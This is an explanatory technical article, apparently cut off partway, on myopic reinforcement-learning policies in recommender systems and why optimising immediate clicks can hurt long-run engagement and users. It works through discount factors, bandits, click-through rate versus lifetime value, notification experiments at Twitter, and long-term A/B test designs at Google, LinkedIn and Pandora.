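# Myopia in reinforcement learning: when maximising immediate reward fails users in the long run

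## What makes a policy myopic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, in which each decision can change the circumstances of the next. The learning program, or agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its later choices to score higher. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots, and run recommender systems, the software that chooses the next article, song, advertisement or product a person sees.

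A recommender is myopic when its objective counts only the immediate reward, usually a click, and ignores how each choice affects the person's later visits. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper on podcast recommendation at Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) report that companies almost invariably train recommenders on short-term metrics, even though people use them repeatedly over long periods. They also report that the shows a listener is most likely to try once are often not the ones that listener will stick with. A system that ranks shows by the chance of a first play can therefore fill the screen with podcasts that people drop.

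### State, action, reward and return

Online advertising is a simple example of a reinforcement learning problem. *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) treats each visit to a website as one decision. The *state* is the information the program uses to make that decision, here a list of facts about the visitor such as the time since the last visit and how often each offer has already appeared. The *action* is the ad the program shows. The *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the decision rule, written π(a|s), the probability of showing ad *a* to a visitor in state *s*. One person's visits, in order, form a *trajectory*, which the researchers capped at 20 visits because few visitors in their data had more.

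The problem is sequential because an action can change the next state. A user who has seen the same promotion five times may stop looking at promotions altogether, which *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) calls recommendation fatigue. The fifth promotion then reduces clicks on the sixth and seventh visits, but the reward for the fifth does not include that loss.

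To count it, one has to add up rewards over time. The *return* from visit *t* onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at visit *t* and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the arithmetic: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17. He also offers a way to read the number. Setting γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so the agent plans as if it had about 1/(1 − γ) steps left. That figure is the effective horizon: 10 steps for γ = 0.9, and 100 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, and the agent is, as Murphy puts it, completely myopic.

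The return belongs to a whole history, but a program has to choose one action at a time. The *Q-function* connects the two. It gives the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then } \pi\right] = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

A myopic policy picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward, $R(s,a)$, and ignores $V^{\pi}(s')$, the expected return from the next state $s'$.

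A made-up example illustrates the effect of the second term. Article A has a 10% chance of a click now, and readers who see it click an average of 0.50 times on later visits. Article B has a 7% chance now and leads to an average of 0.60 later clicks. For simplicity, the later clicks are discounted by a single factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 and B is worth 0.07 + 0.54 = 0.61, so B wins. With γ = 0, A wins. The order flips at γ = 0.3, where B's 0.10 extra later clicks are worth 0.03 after discounting, which equals the difference in immediate clicks. A myopic policy does worse only when actions differ in their effect on future rewards. If both articles led to the same number of later clicks, A would win at every γ and a myopic policy would lose nothing.

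### The contextual bandit

Most personalised advertising and much news selection use one of two myopic methods. The simpler one trains a model to predict clicks and shows the item with the highest predicted chance of a click. The other is the *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the bandit problem, a gambler has to work out which of several machines with unknown payouts to play. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees some information before each pull.

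Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to the front page of Yahoo. On each trial, their algorithm observes a user and a pool of articles, picks one article, and sees whether the user clicks. It updates its estimates before the next trial, but learns nothing about the articles it didn't pick. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. On a log of more than 33 million events, the new algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

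The limitation is in how a contextual bandit models the world. Murphy defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the next context does not depend on the last context or the last action. For a website, this means that each visitor is drawn afresh from the same population, whatever the site has just shown, and that two visits by the same person are treated as visits by two unrelated people.

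Suppose a reader clicks on a lurid headline on Monday, feels cheated, and never comes back. The bandit logs a reward of 1 for Monday. Her absence on Tuesday produces no log entry, and even if she had returned and clicked on nothing, the algorithm would have attributed that 0 to Tuesday's article. The objective has no term for the effect of Monday's headline on Tuesday's visit. More data will not help, because the algorithm does not estimate this effect.

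A system can remember a user's history and still be myopic. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh), a longer treatment of the same advertising problem, describes a myopic system whose features included the number of visits so far and the count of earlier clicks. The system still trained its models to predict only the immediate click.

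*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, as a sequence of contextual bandits in which the context depends on earlier states and actions. Without that dependence, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit.

A bandit's reward need not be a click, however. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit that learns from a delayed measure of long-term satisfaction. The full reward may take several weeks to arrive, while quicker proxies reflect the goal only imperfectly. Such a bandit still ignores how one recommendation changes the situation for the next, but its reward includes effects that appear well after the click. Whether a system is myopic therefore depends on its reward as well as its type of algorithm.

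### Greed and exploration

The word "greedy" causes a good deal of confusion here, because people use it for at least three things. In the broadest sense it means choosing the highest-scoring action, and everything then depends on the score. A policy that is greedy on immediate reward is myopic. A policy that is greedy on a Q-function chooses the highest-scoring action in just the same mechanical way, yet it is far-sighted, because the score already contains the expected later rewards. (Without qualification, "greedy" below means greedy on immediate reward.)

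Other writers use the word for a failure to explore, which is a different defect. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) describes neural recommenders as possibly greedy because they do not explore and may get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Exploration means trying actions whose payoff is uncertain to learn about them. A news site that never shows a new article will never find out whether people like it, even if every reader visits only once.

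Exploration does not cure myopia, and the bandit's own yardstick shows why. Li and colleagues measure an algorithm by its regret, the gap between the payoff it collected and the payoff of the best choices:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the article the algorithm picked on trial *t*, and $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected payoff *on that trial*. An algorithm that explored perfectly would learn every click probability exactly and then pick $a_t^*$ every time. This choice is myopic because it could drive readers away and still have zero regret by the bandit's standard.

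The phrase "long run" is ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues aim to maximise clicks in the long run, and they note that exploration reduces clicks at first but increases them later. Their long run is a long series of trials across many users, during which the estimates improve. It does not describe what happens to any one user. Maystre and colleagues point out that both kinds of method learn from past users how to treat future ones, but only reinforcement learning is designed to optimise the sequence of interactions with an individual.

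The two properties vary independently, as four common designs show.

| Policy | What it ranks actions by | Explores? | Myopic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor, always shows the top item | Immediate reward | No | Yes |
| LinUCB on clicks | Immediate reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy on a Q-function (γ above 0) | Expected return | No | No |
| The same, with a random action 10% of the time | Expected return | Yes | No |

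### Why two metrics rank the same policies differently

A team that judges its policies by click-through rate may never see the damage a myopic policy does. Theocharous and colleagues illustrate this with two metrics and a small diagram. Click-through rate (CTR) is total clicks divided by total visits, while lifetime value (LTV) is total clicks divided by total *visitors*. Their definitions multiply both by 100, but the diagram uses plain ratios. LTV is the average undiscounted return per person (γ = 1).

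In the diagram, Policy 1 is greedy. Half of its visits end in a click and nobody comes back, so its CTR and LTV are both 0.5. Under Policy 2, four people make 17 visits in total and click six times, mostly towards the end. Its CTR is 6/17, or 0.35, and its LTV is 6/4, or 1.5. Policy 1 has the higher CTR, but Policy 2 has three times the LTV.

A simple identity explains the reversal:

$$\text{LTV} = \text{CTR} \times \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{visitors}}$$

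Policy 1 has one visit per visitor, so its LTV is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Policy 2 has 17/4 = 4.25 visits per visitor, so its LTV is 0.353 × 4.25 = 1.5. If both policies had produced the same number of visits per visitor, the two metrics would have ranked them the same way. They disagree because CTR divides by the number of visits, which the policy itself affects, so a policy that drives people away isn't penalised for the lost visits. At its lower click rate, Policy 2 needs only about 1.42 visits per visitor to match Policy 1's LTV.

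The researchers illustrate the same point with a car maker's website. One strategy immediately offers every visitor a discount on a BMW, and people either take it or leave. The other shows an attractive finance offer first, then a deal on servicing, and only then the discount. The researchers argue that the slower strategy would bring more interactions, and eventually more clicks and purchases per customer. The example and its diagram are hypothetical and have no data behind them, unlike the paper's separate test on real bank advertisements. They do show how the two metrics can disagree.

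A discount factor above zero doesn't guarantee that a policy is far-sighted, because the benefits may arrive beyond the effective horizon. Suppose, roughly, that every click under Policy 2 comes three visits after the person's first. The discounted return per person is then 1.5 × γ³. With γ = 0.9 this is 1.09, well above Policy 1's 0.5, but with γ = 0.5 it is 0.19, so Policy 1 has the higher return.

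### Whose long run

So far "better" has meant more clicks per person, which is the company's measure. In the BMW example, a customer who arrived ready to buy might much prefer getting the discount on her first visit to being taken through finance and servicing first. Policy 2 earns more from her, but it may also waste her time.

Three quantities need to be distinguished: the immediate reward, such as a click; the platform's long-run metric, such as lifetime value or retention (whether, or how soon, a person comes back); and the user's own long-run interest, which the platform usually does not observe. For someone opening a video app late in the evening, the immediate reward might favour the clip she is most likely to tap, the platform's long-run metric might favour a serial that will bring her back every night, and her own long-run interest might favour going to bed.

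Even the platform's metric is hard to define. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study at the image-sharing site Pinterest, combines several signals because no single one fully captures long-term user value there. Any such metric also differs from the user's interest. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reflects this difference by defining regret as the user's loss from taking the system's advice, not the platform's loss from giving poor advice.

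A longer horizon does not close that second gap. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximises total engagement over a whole series of interactions, so the algorithm is not myopic. The platform in that model values how long people stay engaged, whereas the deliberate side of the user's mind values the reward she gets from that time. The algorithm can therefore pursue engagement at the expense of that reward, however long its horizon.

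The advertising research has the same gap between its stated aim and its reward formula. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues say their systems aim to pursue long-term objectives for both the user and the business. But the reward is 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and 0 when she does not, so it reflects her interest only as far as her acceptances reveal it.

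## Checking whether greedy optimisation will fail in a given system

A myopic policy is easy to train and test, and in some systems it is also the best policy available. Before replacing a click model with something more elaborate, a team should check whether ignoring future reward makes the click model choose worse actions. The Q-function has two terms, the immediate reward and the discounted return from the next state, and a myopic policy uses only the first. It still picks the right action if the second term is the same for every action, or if the action with the largest first term also has the largest second term.

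### When the myopic policy is optimal

The easiest case to recognise is a system whose actions do not affect later states. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto note that an agent in such a system can maximise its whole return by maximising each reward separately. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017) includes a mathematical version of this case, in which the myopic policy is optimal for tracking a random quantity whose successive values are independent draws from one distribution. An airport screen that suggests a restaurant to passing travellers comes close, because few of them will see it again and a bad suggestion to one traveller does not change who walks up next. In an office canteen, the same screen would no longer meet the condition, because the same people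 pass it every day and someone who ate badly on Monday may ignore it on Tuesday.

In other systems, actions do affect later states, but the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the best future. A well-studied example comes from radio engineering. A sender has several channels, each of which switches at random between good and bad. It can check only one channel per time slot, and if that channel is good, it transmits and earns a reward of 1. Checking changes what the sender knows, which is the state for its next decision, but doesn't change the channel. Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, proved that the greedy policy of always checking the channel most likely to be good is optimal for any number of channels, as long as a good channel is at least as likely as a bad one to be good in the next slot. The sender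 stays on a channel while it is good, because that channel is also the most likely to be good in the next slot, and moves it to the back of the queue when it turns bad.

A myopic policy that is optimal in one system can stop being optimal after a small change. Ahmad and colleagues showed that if good channels tend to turn bad and bad ones tend to turn good, the myopic policy is still optimal with two or three channels, but they found a counterexample with four. Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, instead let the sender check more channels than it can use. The sender can then use the spare check to explore, and the myopic policy is guaranteed to be optimal under narrower conditions. Suppose the sender checks two channels and uses one, a good channel stays good with probability 0.8, and a bad one turns good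 with probability 0.4. Their finite-horizon theorem then covers only discount factors up to 1/3. Above that, the myopic policy may still be optimal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Voluntary renewable energy schemes are a simpler case. In the model in *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026), a programme that adds as much capacity as it can in each period, up to a fixed target, reaches every intermediate level at least as early as any other feasible programme, so building fast now never puts it behind later. This would change if expanding too quickly deterred the customers who pay for later expansion.

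Greedy choices can also survive when neither condition holds exactly, provided the future loss is smaller than the immediate gain. Write *g* for the greedy action and $V^{g}$ for the expected return from being greedy ever after. The greedy policy is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative *a*,

$$R(s,g) - R(s,a) \;\ge\; \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[V^{g}(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V^{g}(s') \mid s,g]\right)$$

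The left side is the immediate reward the alternative gives up, and the right side is the later reward it gains if the system goes straight back to being greedy. Liu and colleagues proved for their problem that if any better policy exists, then some single departure of this kind also does better than staying greedy. The same principle holds for discounted decision problems in general. A team can therefore learn whether a far-sighted policy would help without building one. It can swap a single recommendation, leave the current system running, and compare what happens afterwards.

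In Liu and colleagues' model, a difference between two states shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the right side will be small when that factor is small. If the factor is 0.2, a difference of 0.5 in the chance that a channel is good becomes 0.1 in the next slot and 0.02 in the one after, so a patient policy has little to gain. By the same reasoning, an irritating advertisement does a website little harm if people have forgotten it by their next visit, but may do a great deal of harm if it makes them install an ad blocker.

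### A two-state example

A small invented model shows the failure. A reader is either trusting or disillusioned. If the system shows a trusting reader a clickbait article, it receives a reward of 1.0, but she becomes permanently disillusioned. If it shows her a sound article instead, it receives 0.6 and she stays trusting. A disillusioned reader gives a reward of 0.2 for any article.

The myopic policy shows clickbait, since 1.0 is more than 0.6. To check that choice, start with the disillusioned state, where the reader gives 0.2 at every visit forever. A constant reward *r* has a discounted sum of *r*/(1 − γ), so

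$$V(\text{disillusioned}) = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}$$

Showing clickbait to a trusting reader earns 1.0 once and then the disillusioned value, one step later. Showing her sound articles at every visit earns 0.6 each time:

$$\text{clickbait} = 1.0 + \gamma\,\frac{0.2}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{sound} = \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − γ, the sound article wins when 0.6 > 1 − 0.8γ, which means when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.5 both are worth 1.2. At γ = 0.9 the disillusioned state is worth 2.0, so clickbait is worth 1.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8 and the sound article is worth 6.0. Ten visits with no discounting give the same totals, 1.0 + 9 × 0.2 and 10 × 0.6. Nor does it help to build up trust for a while and then cash it in. The value of showing *n* sound articles followed by clickbait is a weighted average of 6.0 and 2.8, so it never beats 6.0. (If the site knew which visit was the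 reader's last, it would do best to show her clickbait on that one.)

The single-swap test also detects the fault here. Showing one sound article and then returning to clickbait has a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.12, which is more than the 2.8 from always showing clickbait. The swap gains only 0.32, while a full change of policy gains 3.2, so a small gain in this test does not mean that the problem is small.

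Whether clickbait is the better policy also depends on how much damage it does. Suppose each clickbait article disillusions a trusting reader with probability *p*. At γ = 0.9, always showing clickbait is worth (1 + 1.8*p*)/(0.1 + 0.9*p*), which equals 6.0 at *p* = 1/9. If fewer than one clickbait article in nine does lasting harm, the myopic policy is optimal by the reward as the site defines it. Somebody has to measure *p* to find out whether this is the case, because reasoning about clickbait in general can't settle it.

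The effect of clickbait is best measured among newer readers. On a site that has run the myopic policy for years, most long-standing readers will already be disillusioned and give a reward of 0.2 whatever they are shown. An experiment on them would find no difference between clickbait and sound articles, in the short run or the long run.

### What a click model leaves out

Real systems do not come with two labelled states, so it helps to have a list of places where the loss could appear. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, break monthly usage into three factors:

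$$\frac{\text{usage}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{reward}}{\text{recommendation}} \times \frac{\text{recommendations}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{month}}$$

A user's monthly clicks equal clicks per recommendation times recommendations per session times sessions per month, where a session is one continuous stretch of use. A click model is trained on the first factor alone and will raise it even if the other two fall. Suppose a site gets 0.10 clicks per recommendation, with 20 recommendations per session and 12 sessions a month, or 24 clicks a month per user. A new model raises the click rate to 0.12, a 20% improvement. If sessions shorten to 18 recommendations and users come 10 times a month, the total falls to 21.6 clicks, a loss of 10%.

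A system can optimise for more than the next click and still fail to account for the third factor. Mazoure and colleagues illustrate this with an invented online shop, where a user can start up to five sessions a month and sees two recommendations in each. A bandit trained on purchases finds two items that sell half the time and recommends only those, so users never learn what else the shop stocks and do not come back for it. A reinforcement learning system that treats each session as a separate problem makes a sale in every session. But it never uses a recommendation to show people the rest of the stock, because the benefit would come only in a later session, so it gets fewer sessions than it could have.

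Their simulations suggest that training on clicks hurts long-term reward, but the results are noisy. They trained five methods in a shopping simulator, once on clicks and once on a long-term reward, and scored all of them on the long-term reward. Four of the five did better when trained on the long-term reward, including their own method, which scored 0.33 rather than 0.02. The exception was a plain contextual bandit, which scored −0.02 rather than 0.11. Most of the reported uncertainties were between 0.14 and 0.25, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

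### Push notifications at Twitter

Push notifications are an unusual case because one can work out the myopic policy without any data. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, studied the system Twitter used to send them. At regular intervals, it chose the top-ranked post for each user and decided whether to send it. The objective was the discounted number of notifications that the user opens. With γ = 0, the best policy is always to send, because any notification sent has some chance of being opened, however small, and not sending gives no immediate reward. All the harm comes later, when people learn to ignore the notifications, turn them off, or uninstall the app.

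Twitter had dealt with this by hand, as most companies do. It capped the number of notifications per day and sent one only if the predicted chance that the user would open it was above a threshold. Engineers set a threshold for each of six types of user by running experiments at different values, which took so much work that they rarely repeated it.

O'Brien and colleagues replaced these thresholds with ones calculated from a model of how users react. The model's state is a *streak*, meaning the number of notifications in a row that a person has opened (counted as positive) or ignored (counted as negative). They used the first half of each user's history to estimate that person's usual open rate, and the second half to measure how far the open rate was above or below usual at each streak. In all six user types, people were more likely than usual to open the next notification after a run of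 opens and less likely after a run of ignores.

That pattern could appear even if one notification had no effect on the response to the next. Someone who opens everything at weekends and nothing on weekdays would produce the same streaks, whatever Twitter sent. Because the old system had sent nearly everything, the logs didn't show what happens when it sends less. The researchers therefore added a parameter, κ, to set the share of the pattern they assumed was causal. At κ = 0, notifications have no effect on later behaviour, and the best policy under the model is to send everything.

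The decision rule follows from comparing two values. Let *q* be the chance that the user opens this notification, given her streak. Let $V_+$, $V_-$ and $V_0$ be the expected future opens after an opened notification, an ignored one, and none at all. Sending is worth $q(1+\gamma V_+) + (1-q)\gamma V_-$ and holding back is worth $\gamma V_0$, so the system should send when

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,(V_0 - V_-)}{1 + \gamma\,(V_+ - V_-)}$$

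The numerator is the damage done by an ignored notification. If γ or the damage is zero, the threshold is zero and the system always sends. O'Brien and colleagues solved the model in a few minutes on an ordinary computer and stored a threshold for every combination of user type and streak. An experiment on live users then tested whether these thresholds helped.

That experiment ran for 33 days, and each user stayed under the same policy throughout. Some groups also had a higher daily cap. The changes below are relative to the hand-tuned thresholds.

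| Policy | Daily cap | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.4 | unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

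The streak model with κ = 0.2 sent fewer notifications than the old system, and people opened a larger share of them. Slightly more people also used Twitter each day. O'Brien and colleagues present this as an improvement on every measure, although the change in the number of people who kept notifications on was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is much less clear from the table whether the myopic policy did any harm. Sending everything produced more daily users than any version of the streak model. It also produced more opens, about 2.8% more than the old system (1.168 × 0.880), against 1.7% for the streak model at κ = 0.2. The extra notifications were opened at only about a sixth of the usual rate, but they still added to the total. So the myopic policy, which the researchers set out to beat, scored highest on their own objective when summed over 33 days.

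One explanation is that the harm is slow. A 33-day test can't record someone switching off notifications in the third month, and even within the test such events were too rare to measure well. Another explanation is that the harm is smaller than the streaks suggest, which would fit the loss of daily users at higher values of κ. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the daily cap changed along with κ. It does show that a far-sighted policy can match the old system's usage while interrupting people less, which may be reason enough to prefer it.

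### How actions change the future

Several mechanisms could be acting at once in the Twitter case, and some do longer-lasting damage than others. Recommendation fatigue may lift after a rest, while trust lost to clickbait can take longer to repair. Habits can help or hurt. Useful notifications may teach someone to look at the next one, while a shop that shows only two products teaches people to visit only for those. Leaving is the most serious because better recommendations cannot win back a person who no longer sees them.

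Bastani, Harsha and colleagues built a bandit model of this last mechanism in *Sequential Learning of Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*. A new customer arrives with unknown tastes, and the platform recommends one product at a time. If a product's value to her is below her favourite's by more than a margin ρ, she leaves with probability *p* and gets nothing from the platform from then on. When *p* is zero, this is the ordinary bandit problem, in which customers stay however bad the recommendations are.

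In this model, a platform that already knew the customer's tastes could safely be greedy. Her favourite product has the highest immediate value and carries no risk of driving her away, so the best action now is also the best in the long run. Greedy optimisation does not fail merely because users can leave. It fails in the clickbait example because the article that earns the most today is also the harmful one.

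In Bastani and colleagues' model, the problem arises because the system has to learn which product is best. They proved that no algorithm can do well for every customer, since the first recommendation will be wrong for some of them. Standard bandit algorithms do worse because they must keep trying other products to be sure of finding the best one, and if customers are intolerant enough, every customer eventually leaves. With *p* = 10%, a customer who receives 20 intolerable recommendations has only a 12% chance of staying. A system that drops deliberate exploration and always recommends the product with the highest estimated value can also fail. Noisy feedback can mislead it into offering something intolerable, and when customers are patient it can get stuck permanently on an inferior product.

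The proposed remedy is to choose a set of similar products that most people would tolerate before the customer arrives, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm within that set. In simulations, customers stayed 2.2 times as long as under the standard methods when *p* was 50%, and 4.4 times as long when it was 100%. On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the average stay rose by up to 80%. People with unusual tastes are worse off, because the product they would have liked best may not be in the set.

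To find evidence that real customers behave this way, Bastani and colleagues analysed seven email campaigns that an airline sent to 130,510 members of its loyalty scheme over a year. Every member got the same offers, so how well an offer suited a person varied by accident. They used clicks on the first five campaigns to score how relevant the last two were to each person, and then predicted clicks on the seventh. The sixth campaign's relevance had a coefficient of 0.06, three times the coefficient for the seventh campaign's relevance. They conclude that a poor offer puts people off the next email. That may be true, but the scores come from past clicks, so a high score may also identify people who click on most emails. To test this more reliably, the airline would need to vary the offers at random, as companies have done in field experiments on advertisements and notification volume.

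### Questions to ask of a system

1. Do the same people come back, and does the system choose for them again? If not, the myopic policy is probably optimal.
2. Does a recommendation change anything about the next visit, such as the chance of a click, the length of the session, or whether the visit happens at all?
3. When it does, is the item with the highest immediate reward also the one that people come back after? If so, greedy choices may be safe even though they have large later effects.
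4. Does the effect fade before the next visit, or does it last for months?
5. Which of the three usage factors can the training objective register, and what has happened to the other two since the system launched?
6. Can the system choose to do nothing, and would its objective ever favour that?
7. If the team swaps one recommendation and then lets the current system carry on, does later reward rise by more than the immediate reward falls?
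8. Do the people in the data include new users, or only those who have already lost trust and those who never minded?

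## Measuring long-run effects by experiment

Companies usually measure how a change affects users with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign people to the current system (A) or the new one (B) and compare the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities, puts the typical length of these tests at between three days and three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less. The damage from a myopic policy can take much longer than that to appear.

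### How a short test gets the sign wrong

A test result has the wrong sign when it shows a gain from a change that eventually causes a loss, or the reverse. One reason this happens is that people take time to learn, so for the first few weeks they respond to the new system with habits they formed under the old one. For example, someone who has always found an app's notifications useful will keep opening them for a while after they get worse.

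The other reason is that people who leave drop out of the metric, as already seen with click-through rate. Suppose a new ranking raises clicks per visit by 20% but drives away 5% of its remaining users every week, while nobody leaves the control group and everyone who stays in either group visits as often as before. The new ranking is still 8% ahead in total weekly clicks after two weeks (1.2 × 0.95²), but it is 2% behind after four weeks and 35% behind after twelve. Clicks per visit stay 20% higher the whole time. Running the test for longer therefore corrects the total but not the per-visit figure, so the analyst has to divide total clicks by the number of people originally assigned to the group, counting absent people as zeros.

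In practice, effects seem to rarely reverse sign. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months, and that Microsoft found no significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects more often change in size. At Pinterest, for example, adding badges increased the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. This evidence is limited because two months may still be too early to see long-run effects, and because companies tend to stop tests with very large effects, so the tests that run for long are not typical.

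The known exceptions include changes to how a platform weighs the quality of its content, where one would expect a click model to go wrong. Sigerson and colleagues list several. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) had already described two of them.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality scores, including one for clickbait, from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
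| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Bing deliberately makes its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their queries | People come back less often |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

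The notification test ran for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues give the direction of both changes but not their size, so it is hard to say how much Facebook gained by waiting. If Facebook had stopped the test while usage was still down, it would have concluded that the extra notifications were worth sending. This is relevant to the Twitter experiment described earlier, in which sending everything produced the most daily users over 33 days.

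The effect of sending fewer notifications depends on which ones are dropped. At Instagram, Meta (2022) replaced a model that predicted clicks with one that estimated how much a notification would change the person's behaviour. The company sent substantially fewer notifications and found no decline in engagement. Many of the notifications that the click model favoured had apparently gone to people who would have used the app anyway.

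### Separating learning from the direct effect

The simplest long-run design is a *holdout*. The company assigns users to groups by applying a fixed formula to their ID numbers, so each person always falls in the same group and new users join the groups in the same proportions as old ones. It then keeps each group on the same policy for months or years and compares total use per person assigned. The difference includes the direct effect of the change and the effect of whatever people have learned from it, which is enough for a team to choose between two policies.

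A team that wants to know whether users are learning to ignore something has to separate the two. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they did this for the ads on Google's search pages. They had found it basically impossible to isolate learning by adjusting the results of a long test, because the direct effect of a change shifts with the seasons and with other updates, and these shifts can be larger than the learning. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

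1. Give both groups treatment A for a while and check that they behave alike.
2. Give one group A and the other B, usually for about three months.
3. Give both groups the same treatment again and compare them.

In the third step, called the *post-period*, no direct effect remains. If the people who used to see B now click on fewer ads than the others, they have learned from B to ignore ads.

The drawback is that nothing comes out until the treatment has ended. To follow the learning while it happens, Google's researchers added another group. Every day they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw A, and showed that sample B for one day only. On any day *t*, this sample and the long-term B group see the same thing and differ only in their history:

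$$\text{learning}(t) = \bar{Y}_t(\text{B every day so far}) - \bar{Y}_t(\text{B today only})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_t$ is the group's average behaviour on that day, such as its rate of clicking on ads. If the long-term group clicks on 4.5% of ads and the one-day group on 5%, learning has lowered the click rate by half a percentage point. Both designs can miss people who stop using the site, because the click rate covers only those who remain. Google also tracked cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser, so it could not follow anyone who deleted them.

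Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at the same rate in all ten cases. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call a fall in this willingness *ads blindness* and a rise *ads sightedness*. They conclude that both depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it links to. A bad ad therefore makes people less likely to click on Google's later ads, including good ones.

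Google acted on these results by changing its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to include an ad's long-term effect on users, and later by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, but their summary gives no figures for either. This is strong evidence that a real company's short-run measure was misleading it, though the people reporting it worked on Google's search ads.

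*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) borrowed the daily-sample idea and found smaller long-term effects. The experiment varied the minimum gap between ads in the feed, with about a million members in each long-term group. Showing ads closer together immediately raised revenue and lowered click rates. Over the next three months, click rates fell further and the revenue gain shrank, but these changes were much smaller than the immediate ones. Daily users adapted quickly and then changed little, while less active members adapted more slowly. Most of the long-term effects were still growing when the researchers reported them.

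### Twenty-one months of radio advertisements

The experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, lasted long enough for the effects to level off. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora formed nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, by combining 3, 4 or 6 advertising breaks per hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% were a control group, with the usual 4 breaks per hour and an average of 1.5 ads per break.

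The groups differed less than planned, because Pandora changed the ads only in its phone apps and did not always have a suitable ad to play. Advertisers pay to reach people of particular ages and in particular cities, so people who hear many ads may differ in other ways from people who hear few. Goli and colleagues therefore used only the differences between the randomised groups. The table shows hours and days for the final month, with the control group set to 100.

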